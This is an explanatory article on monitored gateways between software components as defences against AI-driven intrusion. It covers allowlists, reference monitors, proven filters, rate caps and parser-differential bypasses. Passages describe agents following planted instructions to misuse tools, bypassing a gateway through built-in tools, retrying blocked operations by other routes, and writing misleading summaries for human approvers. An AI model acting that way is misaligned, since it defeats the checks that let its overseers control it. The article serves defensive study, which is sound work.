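# Monitored and logged gateways between software components as a defence against AI-driven intrusion

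## What is a monitored gateway between software components?

A monitored gateway is a program that messages between two parts of a software system must pass through. Large systems, such as those of a bank or an online shop, usually consist of many separate programs, or components, that send one another requests and replies. An intruder who gains control of one component will usually try to reach the others through the same channels. Defenders call this lateral movement. A gateway lets the defender block the intruder's messages, or at least detect and record them.

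The word "gateway" also has an older and wider use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), part of that intelligence agency's security manual, uses it for systems at the borders between whole networks, and requires that a gateway let through only data flows that someone has explicitly authorised. A list of what is permitted, with everything else refused, is called an allowlist. Chandramouli and Butcher (2025), in *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST, describe a gateway as something that "straddles a boundary" and is typically the only way across it. They also want the boundary drawn around each running copy of a service, because a caller inside the company's network deserves no more trust than a caller outside. This principle, known as zero trust, moves gateways from the edge of the network to the connections between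 components.

### Validating, monitoring and logging

To validate messages, the gateway's filter compares each one with a written specification and blocks any that do not conform. Chandramouli and Butcher give the example of a "name" field that must be present, non-empty and shorter than 100 characters. The National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) sets a higher standard for what it calls a constrained interface, across which every exchange is guaranteed to be "valid, meaningful, and appropriate", and a length limit provides only a small part of that guarantee.

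Monitoring means watching messages over time and raising an alert when they break a rule or depart from a normal pattern. Logging means keeping a record of those messages. Chandramouli and Butcher want the record of each request to include at least the time, the caller's identity, the part of the service requested and the outcome. The Australian Signals Directorate asks for records of permitted traffic as well as alerts about attempted intrusions. This is sensible because an attack that gets past the filter leaves traces in the permitted traffic.

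### One order in an online shop

An online shop might have four components: a web front end that customers' browsers connect to, an order service, a payment service and a database. When a customer orders two kettles, the browser's request first passes through a gateway, which checks it for known attack patterns and forwards it to the front end. The front end then sends the order service a message containing a customer number, a product number, a quantity and a delivery address. A second gateway, between the front end and the order service, checks that the message comes from the front end, that the quantity is a whole number between 1 and 20, and that the message contains only fields listed in the specification.

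The order service now looks up the price in the database. The gateway between them allows it to read product details and customers' addresses and to write new orders, and blocks anything else, such as a command to delete the customer table. Next, the order service sends the payment service a request to charge £60 to the customer's stored card, and the gateway on that link checks the format of the order number and the size of the charge. The payment service then contacts the card company over the internet through a gateway that allows connections only to that company.

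Replies pass back through the same gateways, which can check them too. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend that developers mark each field of a reply as public or internal, so that a gateway can remove the internal fields before the reply reaches an outside caller. For example, the customer should receive an order number and a delivery date but no debugging notes.

The order has now left entries in five logs, which an investigator can later match up. A single order gives the monitor little to detect, because it looks for patterns across many orders. If the order service normally reads one customer's address per order but one night reads forty thousand, the total is cause for alarm even though each read may conform to the specification.

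### Common kinds of gateway

The gateway that received the browser's request is a web application firewall (WAF), which checks requests to a web application for attacks. The request often passes next through an API gateway. An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a component accepts. The API gateway receives requests for many components, checks who is calling and how often, and routes each request to the right component. A sidecar is a small proxy that runs beside a single service and handles all of its traffic. Operators usually manage sidecars together, as a "service mesh", with software such as the open-source Istio.

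Other gateways handle egress, the traffic leaving a protected environment. An egress proxy controls which components may contact outside systems and which systems they may contact. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* lists the source application and the destination domain among the properties such a gateway can use to control traffic. A related gateway, the internal package mirror, holds copies of outside code libraries, ideally ones that someone has approved. The shop's developers and build machines download from it instead of from the public internet.

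Governments use a much stricter device between networks with different levels of secrecy. Engineers often call it a guard, and the Australian manual calls it a cross domain solution. The Australian Signals Directorate (2022) gives the example of bringing publicly available data into a SECRET analysis system. The manual requires separate paths for data moving to the more secret network and data moving to the less secret one, each with its own checks. If data only needs to travel one way, the manual recommends a diode, which enforces that direction so that an intruder cannot break in and carry data out along the same path.

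The newest kind of gateway stands between an AI agent and its tools. An agent is a language model that calls other programs to carry out a task, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for those calls. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) proposes a gateway as the single point where an organisation checks an agent's permissions, applies its policies and records what the agent did. It also proposes private registries of tools, the equivalent of a package mirror, because the public MCP registry requires publishers to prove that they own a code repository or domain but does not require a review of the code. If the shop used an AI assistant to issue refunds, this gateway would stand between the assistant and the payment service.

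### Inline and passive placement

All the gateways in the shop are inline, which means the traffic must pass through them and they can stop it. The alternative is a passive sensor, which receives a copy of the traffic while the original continues to its destination. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* draws the same distinction for network sensors in general. A passive sensor can monitor and log, but by the time it detects a problem with the £60 charge, the payment service has already received the message.

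A passive sensor does little harm when it breaks. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS Passive Network Sensor Placement* (2023) treats it as critical that such sensors do not interact with traffic and accidentally slow the network. An inline gateway adds some delay to every message and can halt the shop if it fails. However, most traffic is now encrypted, and a passive sensor's copy of an encrypted message shows who spoke to whom and how much they sent, but not the quantity of kettles. An inline gateway can decrypt the message, check it and encrypt it again. Many organisations use both placements, but only an inline gateway can do all three jobs.

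### The three demands of the reference monitor

To be a defence, a program must do more than sit in the path of the traffic. The usual standard comes from a panel of specialists whom the US Air Force asked how people with different security clearances could safely share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's approach, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list can be drawn as a table, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted actions in each cell. In a table for the shop, the order service's row would contain "charge" under the payment service and nothing under the card company.

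Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that can be shown to be complete. If an attacker can alter the mechanism, its decisions can't be relied on. If some programs run without being checked, they become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and fully tested. If nobody can test the mechanism completely, nobody has grounds for calling the system secure.

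Anderson then applied the demands to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the mechanism, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams of testers had already broken into it.

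The shop can fail in the same ways. First, the requirement that the gateway always be invoked fails whenever traffic can go around it. If the shop's WAF runs on another company's machines, anyone who learns the front end's own network address can send requests directly to it. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to keep such addresses hidden and to make the servers refuse connections from anywhere except the WAF and authorised management networks. Refusing connections is the better protection because a defence should not rest on the attacker's ignorance, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975 and the National Research Council endorses.

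If the shop has one shared gateway at its edge, an intruder who controls the front end can also bypass it by connecting directly to the database. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest that each service accept traffic only from the gateway, or that the gateway attach a credential to each request as proof that the gateway handled it.

Istio's *Egress Gateways* demonstrates the same problem for outgoing traffic. In one step of this guide, the operator sends unencrypted web traffic through the egress gateway while encrypted traffic to the same site still goes out directly. Later, a test program without a sidecar bypasses the running egress gateway and reaches an outside news site. The operator then adds a network rule that blocks the program's outgoing traffic except to the gateway and a few internal services, and the same request times out. It succeeds again once the program has a sidecar and a route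 through the gateway. According to the guide, Istio cannot force outgoing traffic through the gateway by itself, so the operator has to enforce this with a network rule.

"Always" also refers to time. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted checks to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they distrusted any design that saves effort by remembering the result of an earlier check. Modern gateways do remember results, and Chandramouli and Butcher consider this critical for a central gateway because it makes so many checks. But if the shop withdraws the front end's permissions at noon, a gateway still using that morning's result will keep admitting its requests.

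The requirement that a gateway be tamper-proof is especially hard for sidecars to meet. Istio's *Security Best Practices* says there is "minimal security boundary" between an application and its own sidecar, because the two run in the same environment. An intruder that controls the order service may be able to remove or replace that service's sidecar and then send anything. It cannot remove the payment service's sidecar in this way, and that sidecar still inspects what arrives, so the shop should enforce its rules about charges at the payment service's end. People can also tamper with gateways, so the Australian manual calls for separation of duties among administrators and a management path isolated from every network the gateway connects.

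Smallness is the hardest demand to meet. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that ordinary use does not reveal a path left open by mistake, because ordinary users do not try forbidden paths. Only close inspection will find it, and close inspection requires a small design. The gateway in front of the order service might begin with a page of rules. Over the years the team adds support for old login methods, routes for new products and a temporary exception for a warehouse partner. Orders still go through, and nobody notices that the exception now admits requests from anyone. API gateways also commonly handle routing, protocol conversion and caching, each of which adds code to inspect. Probably no general-purpose gateway in use today is small enough to satisfy Anderson. The Australian manual sets a lower standard, which is to test the gateway after every configuration change and at least every six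 months to confirm that it conforms to its expected settings.

### The two threats

A gateway has to defend against both outsiders who send hostile requests and components that an intruder already controls. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) made much the same distinction between the external attacker, who must first gain access, and the malicious user, who already has it. The study's panel thought the defences of its time were largely adequate against the external attacker but found that most systems had no adequate defence against the malicious user.

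In the shop, the outsider might type part of a database command into the "name" field, hoping the database will run it. The command fragment may well be shorter than 100 characters, so the length rule alone will not stop it. But the outsider starts with few privileges and has to send something that an honest customer would not.

A captured order service is harder to deal with. It holds the real keys, so every gateway correctly identifies it as the order service, and its job already entitles it to read addresses and request charges. The reference monitor doesn't help, because Anderson's scheme assumes that the system has identified each user correctly. Anderson did see the danger for networks, where computers accepted one another's messages on the "questionable basis" that the sender was reliable, so a malicious user in control of one machine might compromise them all. An intruder may not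 need full control of a component. In what is known as the confused deputy problem, the intruder gets an uncompromised component to misuse its own authority, and the message that reaches the next gateway looks just as legitimate.

A gateway can narrow an intruder's choices. Anderson observed that a malicious user who can only submit fixed kinds of transaction is less dangerous than one who can write programs, though the first can still probe for flaws with nonsense values and unexpected interruptions. An intruder who has captured an order service behind a good filter is in much the same position. They can misuse the requests the service's specification allows and look for mistakes in the specification or the gateway.

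Either threat may now come from an AI system. An AI-driven intrusion is a break-in in which an AI system chooses and carries out most of the steps. A person may pick the target, but the system decides what to probe, interprets the replies and chooses the next move. This definition excludes an attacker who asks a chatbot to polish a deceptive email, and an older automated tool that runs through a fixed list of attacks. It can include an agent that nobody meant to be hostile. Errico and colleagues describe agents that retry a blocked operation by another route, because doing so is what makes them useful. An intruder that does the same is an adaptive attacker. It changes its behaviour according to what the defence blocks or allows, and it learns something about the gateway's rules from each refusal.

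## What can a gateway check for certain?

An attacker who keeps probing the shop's payment gateway may work out that it refuses any charge above £2,000. Knowing the limit does not get a larger charge through, because the gateway applies the same rule to every attempt. The same holds for any check that a gateway can settle with a yes or no from the message, a written rule and its own records. If a gateway instead scores how suspicious a message looks, the attacker can try small changes to the message that may lower the score.

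The simplest checks a gateway can make with certainty need only the message. More complex checks also need a secret key, a table of permissions or a record of earlier traffic.

### The form of a single message

When the order service asks the payment service to charge £60, the request reaches the gateway as a string of bytes. The gateway's parser, the code that turns raw bytes into fields and values, first has to establish that the bytes follow the grammar of the message format. In JSON, a common text format for such requests, a missing bracket is enough to fail. The gateway then compares the message with a schema, which lists the fields a message must have and the type of each, such as text or a whole number. Last come limits on the values. A specification that covers all three can be short:

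```
A charge request is one JSON object with exactly these five
fields, each appearing once:

action     the text "charge"
order      "ORD-" followed by eight digits
customer   a whole number from 1 to 99999999
amount     a whole number of pence from 1 to 200000
currency   the text "GBP"
```

The request for the two kettles passes:

```
{"action": "charge", "order": "ORD-00048213",
 "customer": 70551, "amount": 6000, "currency": "GBP"}
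```

These two fail:

```
{"action": "charge", "order": "ORD-00048213",
 "customer": 70551, "amount": -6000, "currency": "GBP"}

{"action": "charge", "order": "ORD-00048213",
 "customer": 70551, "amount": 6000, "currency": "GBP",
 "debug": true}
```

The negative amount breaks the limit on values, and a carelessly written payment service might have treated it as a refund. The "debug" field breaks the rule against extra fields, so the gateway blocks it whether it does nothing or switches on a forgotten test mode that skips the card check. The words "each appearing once" matter too, because two parsers can use different copies of a repeated field.

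*Take a SEAT* (Amundson, Cofer and colleagues, 2020) gives a specification of about the same size for positions sent to a drone. The latitude must be between −90 and 90, the longitude between −180 and 180, and the altitude between 0 and 15,000. A fourth field shows whether the altitude is measured from the ground or from sea level. Other messages to the same drone are harder to specify. The command to search along a line contains optional parts and a list of up to 1,024 points, so where a field ends depends on the contents of the fields before it.

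### Listing good messages or bad ones

The specification for charges is an allowlist. Many web application firewalls rely mainly on the opposite, a blocklist of patterns from known attacks. A blocklist would probably pass the charge of minus £60 because it contains no attack code.

The shop's developers need to know what the shop needs to write an allowlist, but they need to know what attackers will do to write a blocklist. A blocklist goes out of date whenever someone finds a new flaw, and an AI system that finds new flaws itself will start with messages that are on nobody's blocklist. If only a malformed order number can trigger a flaw in the payment service, the allowlist protects the service even before anyone discovers the flaw, but neither list helps if a conforming message can trigger it.

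An allowlist also blocks legitimate messages that nobody thought to list. Kodathala (2026), in *AIAUTHZ*, measured this with a gateway for AI agents on simulated banking tasks. Text planted in the agents' data was designed to redirect payments, and the gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that the planted text had induced the agents to make. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. The test was small enough for one payment to cause that drop, so the percentage is a poor guide to other workloads.

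In the same test, none of the attacks achieved its goal even without the gateway, so the allowlist blocked some useful work and prevented no theft. A real bank would probably ask a person to confirm a new payee instead of refusing the payment, so the payment would be delayed rather than lost.

### The sender and the permitted action

A correctly formed charge request may still come from the wrong component. To check the sender, a gateway can require each message to carry a code that only the holder of a secret key could have computed. Kodathala's gateway uses HMAC, a standard method of this kind, for messages that people send to an agent. The code covers the user's identity, the session, a fingerprint of the message's contents, the time and a random number used only once. If an intruder changes the contents, the code no longer matches. If the intruder records a valid message and sends it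 again, the gateway finds the random number in its records and refuses the message. It also refuses any message whose timestamp falls outside a window of 300 seconds by default.

The gateway can then verify that someone with the key produced this message recently and that it has not arrived before. Messages from a compromised order service still pass, because the gateway can't verify who is using the key.

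A gateway can also check whether this sender may do this particular thing. Anderson's table of permissions is a starting point, but the harm often lies in the details of a request. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running many copies of many services across a group of machines. An AI agent that looks after such a system needs permission to change how many copies of a service are running, but the same permission lets it set the number to zero, which shuts the service down. Kubernetes' ordinary permissions cover only actions and types of object, so they can't allow other changes to the number while forbidding zero. A rule that also examines the arguments, meaning the particular values in the request, can easily do this.

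A gateway needs to check both who is making a request and the request's arguments. Kodathala took nine incidents from a published study in which researchers had attacked live AI agents, and ran them against the full gateway and against a version that checked arguments but not identity. The full gateway blocked the attack in all nine incidents, and the reduced version blocked it in four. In the other five, someone posed as the agent's owner and asked for something the owner is allowed to do. A rule that checks only arguments must either allow such a request for everyone or block it for everyone. The reduced version imitates a rival product's policy, but Kodathala did not run that product, so the result shows what the identity check contributes, not which product is better.

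### The order of messages

If the order service sends the £60 request a second time with a fresh code, the copy passes every check described so far. The shop's gateway can detect that the customer has already paid only if it has a record of earlier messages. With that record, it can enforce rules such as "charge each order once" and "never refund more than the customer paid".

Amundson and colleagues write rules of this kind in past-time temporal logic, a notation for statements about everything that has happened up to now. Because these rules refer only to the past, the gateway can check them with certainty. When a refund request arrives, the gateway's records either contain a matching charge or they don't. If the rule is "every charge receives a reply", the gateway can never be sure that the rule has been broken, because the reply may still be on its way. Designers solve this by adding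 a deadline. The gateway can check the rule "every charge receives a reply within five seconds" five seconds after each charge.

Keeping records makes the gateway more complicated. A busy shop will run several copies at once, and if each keeps its own list of paid orders, a second charge for the same order can pass through a copy that has no record of the first. Kodathala's design therefore assumes that all copies share one store for the random numbers and the counts of recent calls.

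### Rate and volume

A gateway can also enforce limits by counting. If the shop lets the order service read at most 500 addresses an hour, the intruder who wanted 40,000 in one night has to stop at 500 or spread the theft over more than three days. The actual bound depends on how the gateway counts. Kodathala's gateway counts within fixed periods, so under an hourly limit of 500 a caller could read 500 addresses just before noon and another 500 just after. It also leaves refused calls out of the count, so that an attacker can't use up everyone's allowance with requests that will be refused. As a result, the limit doesn't slow an attacker who is probing to find out what the rules allow. Podala Narasimha's design handles probing separately by cutting an agent off and calling in a person after repeated refusals.

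A cap on volume limits how much data may leave, whatever the data is. If the shop's database holds 2 TB and the egress gateway lets out 1 GB a day, copying the whole database out would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, which gives the defenders plenty of time to notice. But a 5 KB file containing the shop's secret keys uses only 0.0005% of one day's allowance. Even if the gateway spreads the allowance evenly over the day, at about 12 KB a second, the file gets out in less than half a second. The forty thousand addresses, at perhaps 200 bytes each, come to 8 MB and could also leave on the first day.

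The 2,000 days are a best case for the shop. An intruder who can compress the data to a tenth of its size needs only 200, and one who finds a second way out with its own cap can halve the time again. The shop also has to send out enough legitimate data to keep running, which limits how low it can set the cap.

Volume caps therefore suit very large secrets, and the weights of an advanced AI model are a good example. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who has them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems where the company keeps the weights of its Claude models. In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary and, unlike most of its other measures, experimental. It expected to tighten them until even an intruder who had broken into much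 of the rest of the company would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Setting the limits had also forced Anthropic to learn what data was leaving its systems and how, which it said had already helped its detection work. It gave no figures for the limit or the size of the weights, so an outsider can't repeat the calculation above. It also mentioned moving the weights to networks with no outside connection as a possible later step.

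A cap covers only the links it is on. If a thief copied the weights to another customer's storage at the same cloud provider, the data might never cross a capped link. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists two measures against this kind of route. One prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. The other rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, even when the request carries valid credentials.

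### Filters with a proof of correctness

These checks are certain only if the gateway carries them out correctly, and a handwritten filter may contain mistakes. Removing such mistakes was one aim of Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes BriefCASE, the tools that the aerospace company Collins Aerospace and its partners built for the programme.

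An engineer using BriefCASE starts with a model of the system, a formal description of its components and the connections between them. Analysis tools search the model for weaknesses and propose security requirements, for example that a certain component should receive only well-formed commands. The engineer accepts each requirement or records a reason for leaving it out, then chooses a design change to satisfy each one accepted. BriefCASE can insert a filter, a monitor, or a switch that blocks messages after a monitor raises an alert. It can also move a component into a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the component from the rest of the system. The tool adds the new part to the model and reroutes the connections through it.

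Each new part has a contract that states what it may assume about its input and what it guarantees about its output. A filter assumes nothing about its input and guarantees that everything it passes on is well-formed. A program called a model checker then tests whether the contracts fit together. If the shop's payment service were safe only with positive amounts, its contract would assume them, and the filter in front of it would have to guarantee them. The model checker searches every state the model can reach for a violation, so it finds any mismatch before anyone builds the system.

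The next tool, SPLAT, generates a program from a filter's contract in the programming language CakeML. It then uses a theorem prover, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that the program means exactly the same as the contract. CakeML's compiler, which translates the program into the binary code that the processor runs, has its own machine-checked proof of correctness. SPLAT joins the two proofs to show that the binary matches the contract.

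Amundson and colleagues explain what a proof about a filter has to establish. The contract refers to latitudes and longitudes, but the filter receives only bytes. The engineers therefore also describe how the sender packs the fields into bytes, in a notation where the length of a list can depend on the value of an earlier field. A matching function tries to cut the incoming bytes into pieces that fit this description. The central theorem is that if the function succeeds, the bytes belong to the set of valid messages. This theorem would also be true of a filter that rejected everything, so the stronger result that Cofer and colleagues describe, that the program is equivalent to the contract, matters to anyone who needs valid messages to arrive.

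A filter also runs in an endless loop, in which it fetches a message, tests it, and passes it on or drops it. Amundson and colleagues raise the possibility of a filter that ignores its input and sends out an old, well-formed message it had stored. Each output would conform to the specification, but the drone would be following an outdated order. They rule this out with a further proof about the loop as a whole.

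### A drone and a helicopter

The main example in Cofer and colleagues is a surveillance drone. Its mission computer originally had four pieces of software: a radio link to the ground station, a route planner, a manager that divides each route into waypoints, and a connection to the flight controls. The planner was existing software that ran on Linux. The analysis tools identified the ground station and the planner as the main sources of attack, and the engineers added seven security requirements.

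BriefCASE then put three filters between the radio and the planner, one for each type of command, and a fourth on the planner's output. It also added two monitors. One raises an alert if a planned route enters a forbidden zone or leaves a permitted one, and the other raises an alert if the planner stops responding. The planner was moved, unmodified, into a virtual machine.

The drone also checks more than whether the ground station holds a secret key. It sends the station a challenge, and software there measures the running programs and returns signed evidence. A gate on the drone passes on messages only from stations whose evidence was satisfactory. An intruder who controlled the station could falsify a measurement, so separate software, which the station's main operating system can't reach, measures that operating system too. These checks make a stolen key less useful to an intruder, but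 a trustworthy program can still carry out a bad order from the person using it.

A small operating system kernel called seL4 keeps the drone's components apart. It has a machine-checked proof of correctness that reaches down to its binary code. Another tool configures seL4 and proves that the configuration allows every connection in the model and no others. The intruder in the planner therefore can't alter or bypass the filter, which meets two of Anderson's demands. Each filter does only one job, so the designers could meet his third demand, complete analysis, by proof.

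Cofer and colleagues report that the finished drone withstood a variety of attacks, but they give no counts or details. Their trial on a military helicopter, the CH-47F, is better evidence that ordinary engineers can use the method. The engineers placed a gateway between the helicopter's avionics network and a new wireless network for pilots' and soldiers' tablets. Most had no experience with formal proof, but with the researchers' help in writing the contracts, they finished on time and within budget. The monitors needed more processing time than the team had estimated, so the engineers had to work on speeding them up.

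### Limits of the proofs

The proofs covered only part of the helicopter's system. To inspect encrypted messages, the gateway needed proxies and network adapters, which the team wrote by hand because commercial networking technology was too complicated for the tools to generate them. The proofs for seL4 had not been updated for the helicopter's processor, although the team expected only minor differences. CakeML programs also pause at times to free unused memory, which had caused no problems so far but could in a system that needs strictly predictable timing.

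Amundson and colleagues say that the joined proof "removes places to look for bugs", and that its remaining assumptions show where it stops applying. The most important assumption is that the contract is right. For example, the payment service might count in pounds when the author of the shop's specification thought it counted in pence. A request with an amount of 6000 then conforms to the contract, the filter passes it, and the customer pays £6,000 instead of £60 for two kettles. Proving that the filter matches the contract exactly doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is in the contract.

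Even the short drone specification may contain a mistake. It sets the lowest altitude at 0 whether altitude is measured from the ground or from sea level. The shore of the Dead Sea is more than 400 metres below sea level, so a drone flying low over it would have a negative altitude by the second measure, and a filter that correctly followed the specification would reject the drone's true position. Nobody could find this error by inspecting the filter, because finding it requires asking where the drone will fly.

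A message can satisfy a correct contract and still do harm. The filter on search commands accepts any real coordinates, including those of a place the drone must never visit. The designers added the monitor for forbidden zones to catch such commands, but it depends on someone having drawn the zones correctly.

### The falling cost of proof

Microsoft has used a similar method in ordinary commercial software. Its EverParse tools turn a developer's description of a binary message format into a parser written in C, with a machine-checked proof. The proof shows that the parser has no memory errors and accepts only messages that fit the description. It also shows that the parser never reads the same data twice, so a program that shares the memory can't change a message between the check and its use. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and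 colleagues, 2022) reports that Microsoft replaced handwritten parsers for nearly 100 kinds of message, mainly in the networking part of its Hyper-V virtual machine software.

Until recently such projects needed rare specialists. The verification of seL4 took about 20 person-years, and its proofs now run to more than a million lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) suggests that such work is coming to need much less human labour. Working with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal proof, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A theorem prover can check a proof of that size without a person reading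 it, so an AI system can write most of it without anyone having to trust the AI.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that finds crashes by feeding programs many unusual inputs. This kind of testing covers only the inputs it tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that, for every input under 64 MB at 239 entry points, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux.

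These proofs are useful because gateways are full of open-source parsers, but they establish less than the CASE proofs do. A parser that never crashes may still misread an amount or accept a field that it should reject. To prove that it accepts exactly the right messages, someone first has to specify which messages those are. The shop's specification took five lines, but one for a service with hundreds of request types and a decade of exceptions may take months of asking people what the software is supposed to do. AI systems can help with drafting, but only the shop can decide whether to accept charges of more than £2,000. As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification will probably become most of the work.

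### The same checks on AI agents

A gateway between an AI agent and its tools can use the same kinds of check. They are useful because an agent may follow instructions hidden in a document it reads, but the gateway's decision doesn't depend on whether the agent was fooled. Kodathala gave 15 language models eight scenarios in which someone without authority tried to get the agent to misuse a tool. Each model faced each scenario five times and failed it if it made even one dangerous call. Among the models that completed all eight scenarios, one resisted every attack and the weakest resisted 38%.

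With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this was bound to happen, because the policy reserved those tools for the owner and the test marked every caller as someone else. The result is still useful because it was the same for all 15 models, so an operator can change models without measuring the risk again. A classifier that looks for harmful text flagged only four of the eight attacks, because the others read like ordinary requests.

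The gateway has to be the only route to the tools. In trials with two agent programs, Kodathala left the agents' built-in tools for files, commands and web access switched on alongside the gateway. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools, without contacting the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, which adds them to a request only after approving it. Tools outside the gateway then have no passwords or keys to use.

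Kodathala excludes several dangers from the design's scope. The gateway does not detect planted instructions or stop a model from being deceived. If planted text acts through the authorised user's own session, the only remaining protection is the limits on that user's arguments and call rates. An owner can still order a destructive action that owners are allowed to take, and a series of individually permitted calls can add up to a result nobody wanted. If an attacker takes over the gateway's machine, the design fails completely.

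Podala Narasimha's reference architecture for Kubernetes assumes that the attacker already controls the agent. The gateway examines each call's arguments, and a second check at the Kubernetes control interface enforces some of the same rules. The gateway has more information about who made the request and why, but the second check still works if the agent steals a credential and bypasses the gateway. A person must approve any disruptive change to a live system, and each approval covers one exact call and then expires. The gateway also stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and quarantines any tool whose description changes. The comparison shows for certain that the text has changed, but a reviewer has to decide whether the change is malicious.

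The architecture does not cover attacks on a model's training, and Podala Narasimha lists risks that remain within its scope. A permitted restart may be the wrong decision, and an agent under an attacker's influence can write misleading summaries for the people who approve its actions. Data can leave through the connection to the model's provider, which has to stay open. The design is based on reasoning and still needs testing, because the paper does not report how many attacks it stops or how much time it adds.

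It also shows how easily a written rule can depart from its author's intention. One of the paper's tables lets an agent make changes in development without approval. The sample policy code a few pages earlier approves disruptive changes, such as restarting a service, only in production, and refuses by default anything that no rule permits. A gateway running that code would therefore block the agent's restarts in development, where they do the least harm. Podala Narasimha calls the code illustrative, and the mistake would make the gateway too strict rather than too lax, but a proof that the gateway followed the code perfectly would not have caught it.

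## What gets through when gateway and receiver read a message differently?

A gateway can enforce a correct rule on every message and still let a forbidden one through, because the component behind it parses the message again. The shop's specification for charges requires each field to appear once. Suppose its author had left those words out, and an intruder in the order service sends this:

```
{"action": "charge", "order": "ORD-00048213",
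 "customer": 70551, "amount": 6000, "amount": 600000,
 "currency": "GBP"}
```

A message might contain the price twice, first as 6,000 pence (£60) and then as 600,000 pence (£6,000). The gateway's parser keeps the first value of a repeated field. That price is under the £2,000 limit, so the gateway passes the message on. The payment service's parser keeps the last value, so the service charges the customer £6,000. Neither parser breaks the JSON standard, which recommends unique field names but doesn't forbid repeats. If the gateway logs the value it read, its record will show a charge of £60.

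*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, calls a difference in how two programs read the same message a parser differential, and lists it as one of two common patterns behind input-handling bugs. A verified parser in the gateway doesn't prevent it, because the proof covers only the gateway's reading of the message. If the gateway checks the amount in a payment request, for example, that check protects the payment service only when both parsers read the same amount.

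*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, describes a real case in which programs read the same certificate differently. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file that contains the site's name. When a certificate contained several names, the OpenSSL library returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted later ones as well, and Firefox could accept the certificate for every site. Anyone who checked such a certificate with OpenSSL could have seen only a harmless name, while its holder could pose as a bank to people using either browser.

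Network defenders have known about the problem since at least 1998, when Ptacek and Newsham showed that an attacker could arrange traffic so that an intrusion detection sensor and the computer it was protecting reassembled it into different contents.

### Why parsers keep disagreeing

A gateway and a receiver can read the same message differently partly because programmers were taught to tolerate faulty messages. Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's early standards, told them to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This helped thousands of independently written programs work together, but each programmer had to decide how to repair a faulty message, and two programmers might repair the same fault differently.

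Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) argue in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* that misreadings of the principle are more to blame than the principle itself. An early version called for programs to tolerate technical errors "where the meaning is still clear", and the meaning of a charge with two amounts is not clear. Their amended version starts with "Be definite about what you accept."

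The risk of a mismatch grows with the number of parsers in the path. A customer's order may pass through a WAF, an API gateway and a sidecar before the front end unpacks it. Those four parsers form six pairs that can read the order differently, and a different company may write and update each parser.

No program can compare any two parsers for a rich format and report whether they agree. Sassaman and colleagues use the theory of formal languages to explain why. The theory treats the set of all valid messages as a language and ranks languages by the computing power needed to recognise them. The shop's order numbers, "ORD-" followed by eight digits, form a regular language, which is the simplest class. A program can recognise them in one pass with a fixed amount of memory.

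Formats with nested parts, such as a list of orders that each contain a list of products, need a program that keeps track of which brackets are still open. If the program never has to guess how to continue, the format is deterministic context-free. An algorithm can decide whether two regular or two deterministic context-free grammars describe the same set of messages. For richer classes of grammar the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every pair.

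This result rules out a general procedure, but people can still prove that two particular parsers agree. The theorem concerns grammars, however, and many gateways and services use handwritten parsers. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs agree, even when the format is simple. The parsers must also agree on what a message contains, as well as whether it is valid. Both of the shop's parsers accept the charge with two amounts, and they differ only over what it contains.

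WAFs are also limited because many of their rules are regular expressions, search patterns suited to the simplest class of formal language. Sassaman and colleagues point out that such patterns can't validate nested structures, yet WAFs have to inspect formats full of them.

### Five firewalls and 1,207 bypasses

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that web application firewalls (WAFs) and the applications behind them read differently. They tested the WAFs of Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, and the open-source ModSecurity, all with default settings. They placed small applications behind each WAF. These applications were built with popular web frameworks, which provide ready-made code for tasks such as unpacking requests.

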